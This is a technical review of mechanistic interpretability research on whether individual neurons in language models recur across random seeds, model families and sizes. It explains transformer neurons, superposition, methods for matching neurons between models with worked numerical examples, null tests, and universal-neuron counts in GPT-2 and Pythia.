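# Do neuron-level findings replicate across model families and sizes?

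## What is a neuron-level finding, and what would count as replicating it?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Nearly all are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Within these layers, attention heads move information from one token to another, and feed-forward blocks, also called multilayer perceptrons or MLPs, process each token's information separately. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's behaviour by the numbers inside it. Much early work looked at single neurons, the units that make up an MLP block, and a typical result describes what one neuron does. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron that activates almost exactly when the previous token contains a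 comma, and another that lowers the probability of years (numbers between 1700 and 2050).

A result like this comes from one trained model. Training starts from random numbers, so the comma neuron's layer and position within it don't show where to find a matching neuron in a second model, even one with the same design and training data. Models from different developers usually also differ in design, size, training text and tokenizer (the procedure that cuts text into tokens). We can test whether the finding replicates despite any of these differences, but only after defining what would count as replication.

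### What a neuron computes

The usual picture of a transformer comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, which begins as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers. Every attention head and MLP block reads from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the embedding plus the sum of the outputs of earlier layers. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into one score per vocabulary token, and these scores become the probabilities of the next token.

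In an older model such as GPT-2, one neuron computes

a = σ(u · x + b)

and adds a × v to the residual stream. Here x is the stream vector after normalisation and u is the neuron's input weight vector, so the dot product u · x is large when x points the way u does. The bias b shifts the threshold, and σ is a fixed curve, the activation function. The simplest choice is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero; GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth relative that never falls below about −0.17. The result a is the neuron's activation on that token. So u and b settle which inputs activate the neuron, and the output weight vector v settles what it does to later layers and to the prediction. The medium-sized GPT-2 that Gurnee and colleagues examined has 98,304 of these units.

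Most recent models use a gated neuron instead, which Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, brought into the transformer. The commonest version, SwiGLU, multiplies two readings of the stream:

a = Swish(g · x) × (u · x)

The extra vector g is the gate, and Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)), which is close to zero when z is clearly negative and close to z when z is clearly positive. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that the same neuron can add v to the stream in one context and subtract it in another. For example, if g · x is 3, Swish gives about 2.86, so the activation is about 5.7 when u · x is 2 and about −5.7 when u · x is −2. The description "this neuron activates on dates" is therefore incomplete, because it omits the sign of the activation. Gerstner and Schütze also note that flipping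 the signs of both u and v reverses the sign of the neuron's activation but leaves its effect unchanged. Two models could thus contain functionally identical neurons with opposite activations, and a search for the most similar activations would miss the pair.

Gating also changes the number of neurons. A gated block has three weight matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut the hidden layer from 3,072 units to 2,048 to keep the parameter count the same. The gated versions still gave better predictions, though Shazeer did not explain why. SwiGLU has since become standard in open models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 (*The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, 2026). Testing a GPT-2 finding in one of these models therefore means comparing two different kinds of unit.

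Papers define "neuron" differently. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, use it for a single output dimension of any component, so each layer of the language model BERT has 768 neurons at its output. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, use it for one coordinate of an MLP's hidden layer. Only the narrower definition makes sense for replication, because the activation function acts on each hidden coordinate separately, which makes those coordinates special. The residual stream has no such preferred axes. Rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that touches it to compensate, would give a model with identical behaviour and entirely different coordinates, so there is no reason for coordinate 300 of one model's stream to correspond to any single coordinate of another's. *Polymorphism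 Is Rotation* (2026), which covers models from a two-layer transformer up to Pythia-70M, proposes that features in general recur only up to a rotation, meaning that two training runs learn the same directions once a rotation lines them up.

### Why one neuron often has several meanings

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as "this text is French" or "a quotation is still open". Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to more than one feature. Interpretability would be much easier if every neuron were monosemantic, meaning that it responded to one coherent feature. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) show a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they could not find a feature that all three share.

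The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with a small network that had five features of decreasing importance and only two dimensions to hold them. When the features were usually all present, the network gave the two most important a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Overlapping features interfere with each other, since one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active together and the network can filter out much of the noise. A space of n dimensions has only n perpendicular directions, but the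 number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n, so larger spaces have far more room for superposition.

Superposition is a reason to expect that neuron-level findings may not replicate. If features have to share neurons, two training runs may group them differently. French might share a neuron with legal vocabulary in one model and with cookery in another. Both models would represent French, but neither would have a French neuron that matches the other's. Dravid and colleagues base their account of which neurons recur on this idea. A neuron should recur if one widely useful feature dominates it, but not if it mixes many features.

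### How researchers test what a neuron does

Reading the text on which a neuron activates shows what its activation correlates with, but little about whether the model uses the neuron. Researchers test this by intervening on activations. Ablation fixes a neuron's activation at zero, or at its average, and measures how the output changes. Activation patching overwrites some activations during one run of the model with activations saved from a run on different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher saves the activations from the Eiffel Tower run, then reruns the Colosseum prompt, replacing the activation at one layer and one token position with its saved counterpart. If the answer moves towards "Paris",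 that activation carried the information that separates the two cases; if nothing changes, the information was somewhere else.

Neither method directly shows what a neuron does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate causal relevance (changing this component changes the behaviour) from causal role (this is the operation the component performs). An ablation alone establishes only relevance. They also note that later parts of a network can partly make up for a missing component, by an amount that varies with the input. This complicates comparisons between models, because a neuron whose ablation does a lot of damage in one model and little in another may have the same role in both, with the second model compensating better for its loss.

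Because single neurons are often polysemantic, many researchers now look for features elsewhere, for example with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, called a latent, is a candidate feature and need not align with any neuron.

### The universality hypothesis

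*Zoom In* makes three claims that Olah and colleagues called speculative. The first is that features are the basic units of neural networks. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, small subnetworks that carry out a recognisable computation. The third, the universality hypothesis, is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". Their evidence for universality was two kinds of neuron, curve detectors and detectors of boundaries between coarse and fine texture, which they had found in four image classifiers of different design (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). They described this evidence as anecdotal and left open whether such simple visual features were the rule or the exception.

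How well neuron-level findings replicate determines how much work researchers must redo for each new model. "Zoom In" argues that if the universality hypothesis holds in a strong form, researchers could compile a kind of "periodic table of visual features" and look up the features of new models in it. If the hypothesis is mostly false, they would have to pick a few socially important models "and hope they stop changing every year". Language models do change almost that often. Detailed work on the neurons of GPT-2, which dates from 2019, is useful today only to the extent that its findings carry over to newer models. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the more mechanisms differ between models, the less sense it makes to trace them by hand and the more sense it makes to build automated methods aimed at higher-level representations.

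Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that even if automation were good enough to rerun an analysis on every new model, researchers would have many results about individual models and still need an account of which models resemble each other, and in what respects. This seems right, though it is a better argument for the question's scientific interest than for its urgency.

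Six years later, the hypothesis remains open. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still list it among the field's core hypotheses. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) concludes that some circuits are universal and many are specific to one model or task. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) reports that researchers have not systematically measured how strong the similarities are. It is therefore unresolved whether the strong version (the same components appear everywhere) or the weak version (each model ends up with some solutions from a common stock) is correct.

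### Three things "it replicates" can mean

People who say a neuron-level finding replicates may mean different things. They may mean that the new model has a neuron whose activations rise and fall with the original's on the same text. They may mean that intervening on some neuron in the new model has the same effect on the output as intervening on the original, even if the two neurons' activations look different. Or they may mean only that the search that found the original neuron, run on the new model, returns neurons of the same general kind.

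A hypothetical neuron shows how these can differ. Suppose model A has a neuron whose activation jumps at an opening parenthesis and stays high until the closing one. Ablating it cuts the probability of ")" where the parenthesis should close from 0.60 to 0.30, and its discoverers call it the bracket neuron.

Model B contains a neuron whose activations over a million tokens of text are almost identical to the original neuron's. However, ablating it lowers the probability of ")" only from 0.60 to 0.59. Its output weights feed something else, perhaps a later component that chooses a less formal register inside parentheses. A different neuron closes brackets in B. It stays near zero through most of the parenthesis and activates only once the phrase inside is complete, and ablating it lowers the probability to 0.31. Its activations look little like the original's because the two neurons are active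 on different tokens. If one team matches activations and another matches effects, both report that the bracket neuron replicates in B, but they name different neurons.

In model C, a third team ablates every neuron in turn, as the discoverers did in A. No single ablation lowers the probability of ")" by more than 0.05, but a dozen lower it by between 0.02 and 0.05 each. The team has found something comparable, a small group of neurons that promote the closing bracket, but the original claim that one neuron controls it has failed to replicate in C.

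The activation test has another weakness, which Olah and colleagues recognised early on. A detector of fur texture and a sophisticated detector of dog bodies would be highly correlated on ordinary photographs, even though they are importantly different features. Two neurons in language models could likewise agree over a large body of text and differ only on rare inputs. Matching activations are therefore good evidence that two models respond to the same regularity in the data, but weaker evidence that they treat it the same way. Someone who wants to switch off a behaviour in a new model needs to find the unit that produces it, while someone planning a research programme may be content with a method that keeps working.

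### Levels and axes of similarity

Two published frameworks make finer distinctions. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four kinds of universality by level of abstraction, and each kind is a matter of degree. *Functional* universality concerns what a network or part of one computes, such as whether two models make the same next-token predictions. *Algorithmic* universality concerns the steps of the computation, such as whether transformers that learn to sort strings always learn the same sorting algorithm. *Representational* universality concerns the information inside the network, such as whether every network represents a token's absolute position in the text. *Implementation* universality concerns whether individual components, such as neurons or attention heads, specialise in the same thing in different models.

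A neuron-level finding is a claim about implementation, and models that agree at the other levels can still differ in implementation. Hu and colleagues cite work in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant over training and across model sizes while the components that carried it out changed. Models with the same behaviour can also use different algorithms. In 2023 Zhong and colleagues showed that small networks trained on modular addition (adding as on a clock face) can solve it by more than one algorithm, which looked like a counter-example to universality. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) re-examined the case by measuring the overall shape of the networks' internal representations, found that the networks shared it, and concluded that universality might be true after all. The two papers disagree partly because they compare networks at different levels,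 and networks can use different algorithms without having different representations.

Universality also depends on what differs between the models being compared. Gurnee and colleagues list possible differences in the model (random seed, size, architecture and hyperparameters), the data (amount, order and content) and training (loss function, optimiser, regularisation and later fine-tuning). They consider a change of seed alone to be the smallest of these, so they treat agreement between seeds as a rough bound on the agreement to expect after larger changes.

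Trott's framework sets out five axes along which two components might correspond. It uses attention heads as its example but allows for any component, and the axes apply readily to the bracket neuron. On the *functional* axis, each model has some unit that meets the same functional definition, wherever it sits. On the *positional* axis, the unit also sits in the same layer or at the same relative depth, such as halfway up. On the *developmental* axis, it emerges at the same point in training, for example after two billion tokens. On the *relational* axis, it has the same position relative to other components; for example, the bracket neuron might always come just after a component that detects opening brackets. On the *configurational* axis, the units occupy a similar region or geometric arrangement in weight or activation space.

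Trott regards function as the minimal standard, and probably the only strictly necessary one. The other axes can strengthen the case that two units are the same, and differences along them are also informative. In Trott's test on attention heads that attend to the preceding token, for example, timing was far more regular than position. Gurnee and colleagues use "functional" to describe the input-output behaviour of a network or subnetwork, while Trott uses it to describe what one component does. Trott's sense is much closer to the claim that some unit does the same job.

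### The models in question

Outside researchers can study neurons only in models whose weights are public. Trott observes that existing models are not a representative sample of all possible models. Developers build them for research or commercial reasons. Seven families recur in this literature. The sizes below, in millions (M) or billions (B) of parameters, are those that Dravid and colleagues, Gerstner and Schütze, and Trott used; some families extend beyond these sizes.

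| Family (developer) | Sizes | Activation function | Tokenizer and approximate vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 124M to 1.5B | GELU | Byte-level BPE, 50,000 |
| Pythia (EleutherAI) | 14M to 12B | GELU | GPT-NeoX BPE, 50,000 |
| OPT (Meta) | 125M to 30B | ReLU | GPT-2's BPE, 50,000 |
| Llama 2 and 3 (Meta) | 1B to 8B | SwiGLU | BPE, 32,000 (Llama 2) or 128,000 (Llama 3) |
| Qwen2.5 (Alibaba) | 0.5B to 32B | SwiGLU | Byte-level BPE, 152,000 |
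| Gemma 2 (Google) | 2B and 9B | GeGLU | SentencePiece, 256,000 |
| Mistral (Mistral AI) | 7B | SwiGLU | BPE, 32,000 |

BPE, or byte-pair encoding, builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging frequent neighbouring strings. SentencePiece is a software package for building vocabularies. GeGLU is SwiGLU with GELU in place of Swish. Pythia stands out in the list because researchers can use it to compare models that differ only in their random seed. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained several of the smaller Pythia models again from other seeds and published them.

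Switching model families usually changes several things at once. Going from GPT-2 to OPT keeps the tokenizer but changes the activation function and the training text. Going from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5 changes all three and also replaces plain neurons with gated ones, so a failure to replicate has at least four possible causes besides size. The tokenizer alone can complicate a simple claim. A word that is one token in Gemma's large vocabulary may be three in GPT-2's, so if a neuron in Gemma "activates on the word", its counterpart in GPT-2 may have no single token to activate on.

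## How are neurons in two different models compared?

Researchers label a neuron by its layer and its position in that layer, such as "layer 22, neuron 2882", but the position is arbitrary. Apart from a constant, the output of an MLP block is a sum over its neurons,

Σⱼ σ(uⱼ · x + bⱼ) vⱼ

and the order of the terms in a sum makes no difference. Anyone can swap neurons 5 and 900, moving each one's input weights, bias and output weights together, and the model will compute exactly what it did before. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, set out this symmetry for transformers. One layer of the small GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons, so the number of equivalent orderings has more than 9,000 digits, and each layer can have its own ordering, as *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) points out. The random seed determines which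 one a training run ends up with.

Researchers have to compare neurons in two models through something the models have in common, such as input text or predicted tokens, because raw weights and activation sizes aren't directly comparable. A neuron's input vector u is a list of coordinates in the residual stream, which has no preferred axes, so the same direction can have quite different coordinates in two models. The size of an activation also means little by itself. In a ReLU model, doubling u and the bias b while halving the output vector v doubles the neuron's activation but leaves its output unchanged, an example of what *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) calls positive-scaling symmetry.

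### Correlating activations

The most common method is to run the same text through both models, record every neuron's activation at every position, and look for pairs of neurons whose activations rise and fall together. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, did this with images and four copies of a classifier trained from different random seeds. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) applied the idea to language and ranked each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another model.

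The usual measure is the Pearson correlation. If neuron i in model A has activation aᵢ(t) at position t, and neuron j in model B has activation cⱼ(t), then over N positions

r(i, j) = (1/N) Σₜ [(aᵢ(t) − μᵢ) / sᵢ] × [(cⱼ(t) − μⱼ) / sⱼ]

where μ is a neuron's mean activation and s its standard deviation. The result is 1 if the two activations move in perfect step, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one rises exactly as the other falls. Dividing by the standard deviations removes each neuron's arbitrary scale, which is why Li and colleagues chose this measure. Correlation could in principle miss a curved relationship, so they also tried mutual information, which measures any kind of statistical dependence. Seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

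The calculation covers every possible pair of neurons, about 9.7 billion for two copies of the medium-sized GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues used 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection. Storing every activation was impractical, so they kept running totals of the activations, their squares and their products, and calculated the correlations at the end. Dravid and colleagues report that matching two models of about 100 million parameters takes half an hour on eight A100 graphics processors, and matching two of about 30 billion takes a day.

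Using more text makes the matches more reliable, especially for neurons that rarely activate. As Dravid and colleagues increased the sample from a thousand tokens to 100 million, the set of matched neurons became steadily more stable. They chose 10 million tokens as a compromise between stability and computation.

Both groups look for the highest positive correlation, so in gated models they would miss the sign-flipped pairs that Gerstner and Schütze describe. Ranking pairs by the absolute value of the correlation would find them.

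### When the tokenizers differ

The formula requires both neurons' activations at the same token position t. Models with the same tokenizer split a text into the same positions, but models from different families often use different tokenizers. Gurnee and colleagues gave this as one reason why comparing families is difficult.

Dravid and colleagues compare neurons across models with different tokenizers by aligning tokens according to their byte positions in the text. Each token covers an unbroken run of bytes, so each tokenizer divides the text at particular byte positions. They keep only the boundaries that both tokenizers share, and average each neuron's activations over the tokens between one shared boundary and the next.

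This example uses the sentence "Ana sang unhappily in 1989", with invented tokenizations and activations for one neuron in each model. Vertical bars mark token boundaries inside a span.

| Shared span | Tokens in A | Activations in A | Average | Tokens in B | Activations in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ana | 0 | 0 | Ana | 0 | 0 |
| sang | sang | 0.2 | 0.2 | sang | 1 | 1 |
| unhappily | un \| happily | 0, 0.4 | 0.2 | unhapp \| ily | 0, 2 | 1 |
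| in | in | 0.6 | 0.6 | in | 3 | 3 |
| 1989 | 1989 | 4 | 4 | 198 \| 9 | 2, 8 | 5 |

The two tokenizers split "unhappily" in different places, so neither split is kept and the whole word becomes one span. A's six tokens and B's seven reduce to five shared positions.

The averages have a mean of 1 in A and 2 in B. Subtracting the means leaves −1, −0.8, −0.8, −0.4 and 3 for A, and −2, −1, −1, 1 and 3 for B. Multiplying the two lists position by position and adding up gives 12.2. The squares add up to 11.44 for A and 16 for B. The correlation is therefore

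r = 12.2 / √(11.44 × 16) ≈ 0.90

Five positions are too few to show that two neurons are similar, since any two that peak on the year would correlate highly here. Over millions of positions, a high correlation is much less likely to arise by chance.

The choice to average activations affects the correlation. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) also lines up stretches of matching text, but keeps only the activation on the last token of each stretch, because attention may by then have gathered the meaning of the whole stretch. In the example, this rule changes the values for "unhappily" to 0.4 and 2 and B's value for "1989" to 8, which raises the correlation to 0.97. Averaging weakens the signal of a neuron that activates only once a word is complete, while taking the last token drops the signal of a neuron that activates only on the first piece of a word, for example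 to predict the next piece. Some of the disagreement between two model families may therefore come from the alignment rule.

### Turning correlations into matches

Every neuron in A has a best match in B, however poor, so researchers need a rule for deciding which matches count.

Gurnee and colleagues compare each neuron's best correlation with a baseline. They multiply the activations of each layer in the other model by a matrix of random numbers, which replaces the neurons with random mixtures of neurons. If individual neurons were no more special than any other directions in the layer, these mixtures would match just as well. The excess correlation of neuron i is

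excess(i) = average over models m of [ maxⱼ r(i, j) − maxₖ r(i, k) ]

where j runs over the neurons of model m and k over the random mixtures. They call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, though they say there is "no principled threshold".

The count depends heavily on the cut-off. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, tried three cut-offs on five copies of the small GPT-2. Late in training, 11.3% of neurons passed at 0.4, 5.7% at 0.5 and 2.4% at 0.6. They calculated the excess for one pair of models at a time, whereas Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over four pairs, so a cut-off of 0.5 is a slightly different test in the two papers.

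Dravid and colleagues use a mutual nearest-neighbour rule instead. Neurons i and j match if each is the other's best match:

j = argmax over j′ of r(i, j′), and i = argmax over i′ of r(i′, j)

"Argmax" means the neuron with the highest value. The matched units are called Rosetta Neurons, after a 2023 paper on vision models. The matching rule sets no minimum correlation.

A third option, which Li and colleagues tried, is to match all the neurons one to one in the way that gives the highest total correlation. The example below applies the three rules to two made-up models with three neurons each, assuming a baseline of 0.15 for every neuron in A.

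| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| **a2** | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| **a3** | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.31 |

The excess-correlation rule accepts a1 (0.77) and a2 (0.73) but not a3 (0.16). The mutual rule accepts a1 with b1 and a3 with b3, but not a2, because a2's best match is b1 and b1 matches a1 better. Each rule therefore accepts two of the three neurons, but only a1 is accepted under both. One-to-one pairing gives all three neurons a partner, but a2 is paired with b2 at a correlation of only 0.18.

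Neuron a2 is a near-duplicate of a1, and real models have many near-duplicates. Gurnee and colleagues found 105 neurons in one model that respond to the marker at the start of a text. Excess correlation counts every duplicate that has a good match in the other models, while the mutual rule counts fewer of them. But the mutual rule also counts weak pairs such as a3 and b3, which excess correlation excludes.

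The published counts therefore measure different things, and a percentage of universal neurons can't be compared with a percentage of Rosetta Neurons. Even two counts of Rosetta Neurons may differ in strictness. The original vision paper, *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid et al., 2023), accepted a pair if each neuron was among the other's five best matches, and it reports that this looser rule produces more pairs. Comparisons are safest within one study, where the rule stays the same.

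### Matching by weights

Researchers can compare weights across models by measuring them against other weights in the same model, usually the unembedding, which has one vector for each vocabulary token. The cosine between a neuron's output vector v and a token's unembedding vector shows how strongly the neuron promotes that token, or suppresses it if the cosine is negative. Rotating the residual stream rotates both vectors together, so the cosine doesn't change.

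Doing this for every token gives about 50,000 cosines per neuron in GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues summarise them by the shape of their distribution. Excess kurtosis measures how much of the variation comes from a few extreme values:

excess kurtosis = mean[(c − μ)⁴] / s⁴ − 3

where c is a token's cosine, and μ and s are now the mean and standard deviation of the cosines. The result is zero for a bell curve. Suppose a neuron's cosines follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03, about what random directions would give in the medium-sized GPT-2. If 100 of the 50,000 tokens, say those for years, have a cosine of 0.3 instead, the excess kurtosis rises from 0 to about 13. The skew of the distribution then gives the direction: positive if the neuron promotes the few tokens that stand out, negative if it suppresses them.

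This signature identifies only a type of neuron. A neuron that promotes years and one that promotes pronouns could have the same kurtosis and skew, so to establish a match researchers must also check which tokens each neuron affects most. If the models have different vocabularies, researchers can compare only the tokens or kinds of token that both vocabularies contain. The method works best in late layers. A neuron in an early layer acts mainly through later layers, so its direct effect on the vocabulary may reveal little about its function.

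Researchers can also align two models and match their weights directly. Theus and colleagues look for one rotation of the residual stream, and one reordering of the neurons in each layer, that together make the two models' weights as similar as possible. Finding the best reordering exactly is computationally infeasible, so they improve it one layer at a time. They wanted to blend trained models, and they found straight-line paths between the weights of two independently trained GPT-2 models along which performance dropped little or not at all. A drawback for studying neurons is that the method gives every neuron a partner, even a neuron with no real counterpart. Theus and colleagues got better blends when they let one neuron match a weighted mixture of several, which suggests that one-to-one pairing is often too rigid.

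### Matching by causal effect

A third way to compare neurons is to intervene on one, for example by ablating it, and look for a neuron in the other model where the same intervention changes the output in the same way.

Changing a neuron's activation and measuring the effect can reveal neurons that other methods overlook. Gurnee and colleagues noticed a neuron in the last layer of a GPT-2 model that had unusually large weights but almost no direct effect on the score of any token. They fixed its activation at a series of values and measured how the output changed, using 20 random neurons from the last two layers for comparison. Higher values made the prediction more spread out (raised its entropy) but barely changed the correct token's rank. For neurons that act through a particular attention head, they removed the neuron's contribution from that head's input alone and measured the change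 in what the head attended to. Researchers can repeat these measurements on another model even if its tokenizer or neuron order is different.

Testing neurons by ablation takes much more compute than recording their activations. One pass through a text gives the activations of every neuron, but ablation needs a separate pass for each neuron tested. Gurnee and colleagues used the weights to pick out candidates first.

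Ablating many neurons together takes less compute than ablating them one at a time, but it only tests whether they matter as a group. Nandan and colleagues set all their universal neurons to zero at once and measured the shift in the model's predictions by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. This can't show that the two neurons in a matched pair do the same job. Testing that would require ablating each neuron in its own model and checking whether the predictions change in the same places and in the same way.

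### Ruling out chance matches

Some matches will arise by chance, especially if the matching rule sets no minimum correlation. In an n × n table of independent random numbers, about n/2 entries are the largest in both their row and their column. Real correlations aren't independent, so the number of false matches may differ, but a long list of mutual best matches doesn't by itself show that the two models have similar neurons.

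Dravid and colleagues ran two null tests, in which they applied the same procedure to data where real matches shouldn't exist. In one, they replaced the trained models with untrained ones, whose weights were still random. Very few neurons matched, and the number didn't rise systematically with model size. This rules out the architecture, the starting weights and a big model's larger pool of candidates as the source of the matches. However, the activations of untrained neurons may be distributed very differently from those of trained neurons, which tend to be near zero with occasional large values. Two trained neurons might correlate simply because a few of their large values coincide, and this test might not detect that.

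The other test addressed this by keeping the trained models but shuffling the positions for one of them, so that a neuron's activation in A on one word was compared with a neuron's activation in B on an unrelated word. Each neuron keeps the same set of activations, and only their link to the input is lost. About 20 to 100 matches remained, from models with roughly 40 thousand to 2 million neurons, and again the number did not grow systematically with model size. Nearly all the original matches must therefore depend on the two models responding to the same text. *SharedSAE* (2026), which matches the latents of sparse autoencoders, uses a finer version of this control, shuffling latents only among others that are active about equally often.

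The null tests can't show that a match is interesting, because shuffling destroys trivial matches too. If two neurons both activate strongly at every line break, their match will vanish in the shuffled data, just as a match between two neurons that respond to medical text would. Gurnee and colleagues address the most obvious cases by leaving line breaks and start-of-text markers out of the correlations.

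### Features that don't fit one neuron

All these ways of pairing neurons work badly when two models divide the same features among their neurons differently. Li and colleagues describe one network that uses six units to represent human faces and another that uses five. The networks may represent faces equally well, but one-to-one pairing leaves the sixth unit with an almost unrelated partner.

Correlation drops quickly when one model splits a neuron's role among several neurons. Suppose model A has one neuron that is on only for years, and model B has two, each covering half of the cases. If years are rare in the text, each of B's neurons correlates with A's at about 1/√2, or 0.71. With four equal parts the correlation falls to 0.5, and with ten to 0.32. A four-way split would therefore fail the test for universality once any baseline was subtracted, even though B's neurons together detect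 years exactly as well as A's does. The mutual rule would match A's neuron with at most one of the parts.

Mixing has a similar effect. Dravid and colleagues derive the expected correlation between two neurons that share one feature but are otherwise mixed with unrelated ones. If the shared feature accounts for a fraction p of the variance of the neuron in A, and q of the variance of the neuron in B, their result simplifies to

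r = √(p × q)

If the same feature accounts for 80% of the variance in one neuron from each model, the correlation between the two neurons is 0.8, and at 50% it is 0.5. This holds if the rest of their variance is uncorrelated. A low correlation is therefore weak evidence that the second model lacks the feature.

If a neuron has no close match in the other model, it can sometimes be predicted from a small group of neurons there. Li and colleagues found that 17% of units in the first layer of their image classifiers, and 37% in the second, had no single match with a correlation above 0.5. A model penalised for using many units still predicted the units in these two layers fairly well, using an average of 4.7 units from the other network in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. Predictions were poor in the deeper layers, and Li and colleagues could not tell whether the networks had learned different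 things or the fitting had failed.

Two neurons can have highly correlated activations even though later layers use them differently, as the bracket neuron showed. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) prove something similar for whole networks, which can have similar internal representations but compute different functions, or compute the same function with different representations. Their proofs cover two-layer linear networks, which are far simpler than transformers, but they found the same in simulations of nonlinear networks. They also found that networks whose output withstands small random changes to the weights have much less freedom in how they represent a task, so similar activations may be better evidence of a similar function in some models than in others.

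## How many neurons recur when only the random seed changes?

If changing the random seed is the smallest change to a model, agreement between seeds is a rough upper limit on the agreement to expect after larger changes.

Li and colleagues began this line of work in 2015 with their four image classifiers. The networks were almost equally accurate (58.65% to 58.84% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs), but many of their units did not match. The share of units with no partner correlated above 0.5 was 17% and 37% in the first two layers, 63% and 92% in the next two, and 75% in the fifth. The best pairs still matched almost perfectly. Li and colleagues concluded that networks learn some features reliably and others only sometimes. They searched for partners only within the same layer, so they would have counted a unit as unmatched if its counterpart was one layer away.

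### The count in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues asked the same question about language models. They studied five copies each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, which a Stanford group had retrained from different seeds, as well as Pythia-160M. For each model, they compared one copy with the others and counted the universal neurons, those with an excess correlation above 0.5.

| Model | Neurons | Share universal | Number universal |
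|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | 4.16% | about 1,530 |
| GPT-2 medium | 98,304 | 1.27% | 1,253 |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 1.26% | about 460 |

The paper reports 1.23% for GPT-2 medium, but its count of 1,253 out of 98,304 neurons is 1.27%. The difference of about 44 neurons changes nothing important. The counts for the other two models are calculated from their reported percentages.

A neuron that recurred in one copy usually recurred in all of them. For the universal neurons in GPT-2 medium, the best correlation in the most similar copy averaged only 0.105 higher than in the least similar copy. Matching neurons also tended to be at similar depths.

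It is unclear why GPT-2 small has so many more universal neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universality may decline as models grow, but size can't be the whole explanation. Pythia-160M has the same number of layers and neurons as GPT-2 small, yet its share of universal neurons is close to GPT-2 medium's. The two small models also differ in training text, in how they encode position, and in dropout (randomly zeroing some values during training), which only GPT-2 used.

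The measure may partly explain the difference. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the random baseline in excess correlation may grow with model size faster than the real matches do. GPT-2 medium would then score lower even if its neurons recurred just as well. Holding the baseline fixed across sizes would test this, but it doesn't explain Pythia-160M either. Duplication is a third possible explanation, because GPT-2 small contains more neurons with near-identical weights than the other two models, which would raise its count.

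### What the recurring neurons respond to

Universal neurons differ from ordinary ones in their activation statistics and weights, which can be measured without reading the text that activates them. The input to an ordinary neuron's activation function roughly follows a bell curve. For a universal neuron, the input is usually well below zero and occasionally far above it, as we would expect of a neuron that responds to one specific feature and is otherwise off. Universal neurons also have strongly negative biases and large weights. Training penalised large weights in these models, so these weights probably improve predictions enough to offset the penalty.

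Neurons that are active on almost every token rarely recur when only the seed changes. They are mostly in the first quarter of the model, and their output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, so they subtract some of their input. Gurnee and colleagues list this among the results they can't explain.

To find out what the universal neurons respond to, they read examples by hand and then wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test labels every token yes or no, for instance according to whether it contains a digit. The score is the share of the variance in a neuron's activation a that the label accounts for:

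score = 1 − [(1 − β) × var(a | no) + β × var(a | yes)] / var(a)

β is the fraction of tokens labelled yes. Suppose 1% of tokens contain a digit, and a neuron's activation averages 3 on those tokens (variance 0.5) and 0 on the rest (variance 0.02). The variance within the two groups is 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.025, and the total variance is about 0.114. The score is therefore about 0.78, so "activates on digits" describes the neuron well.

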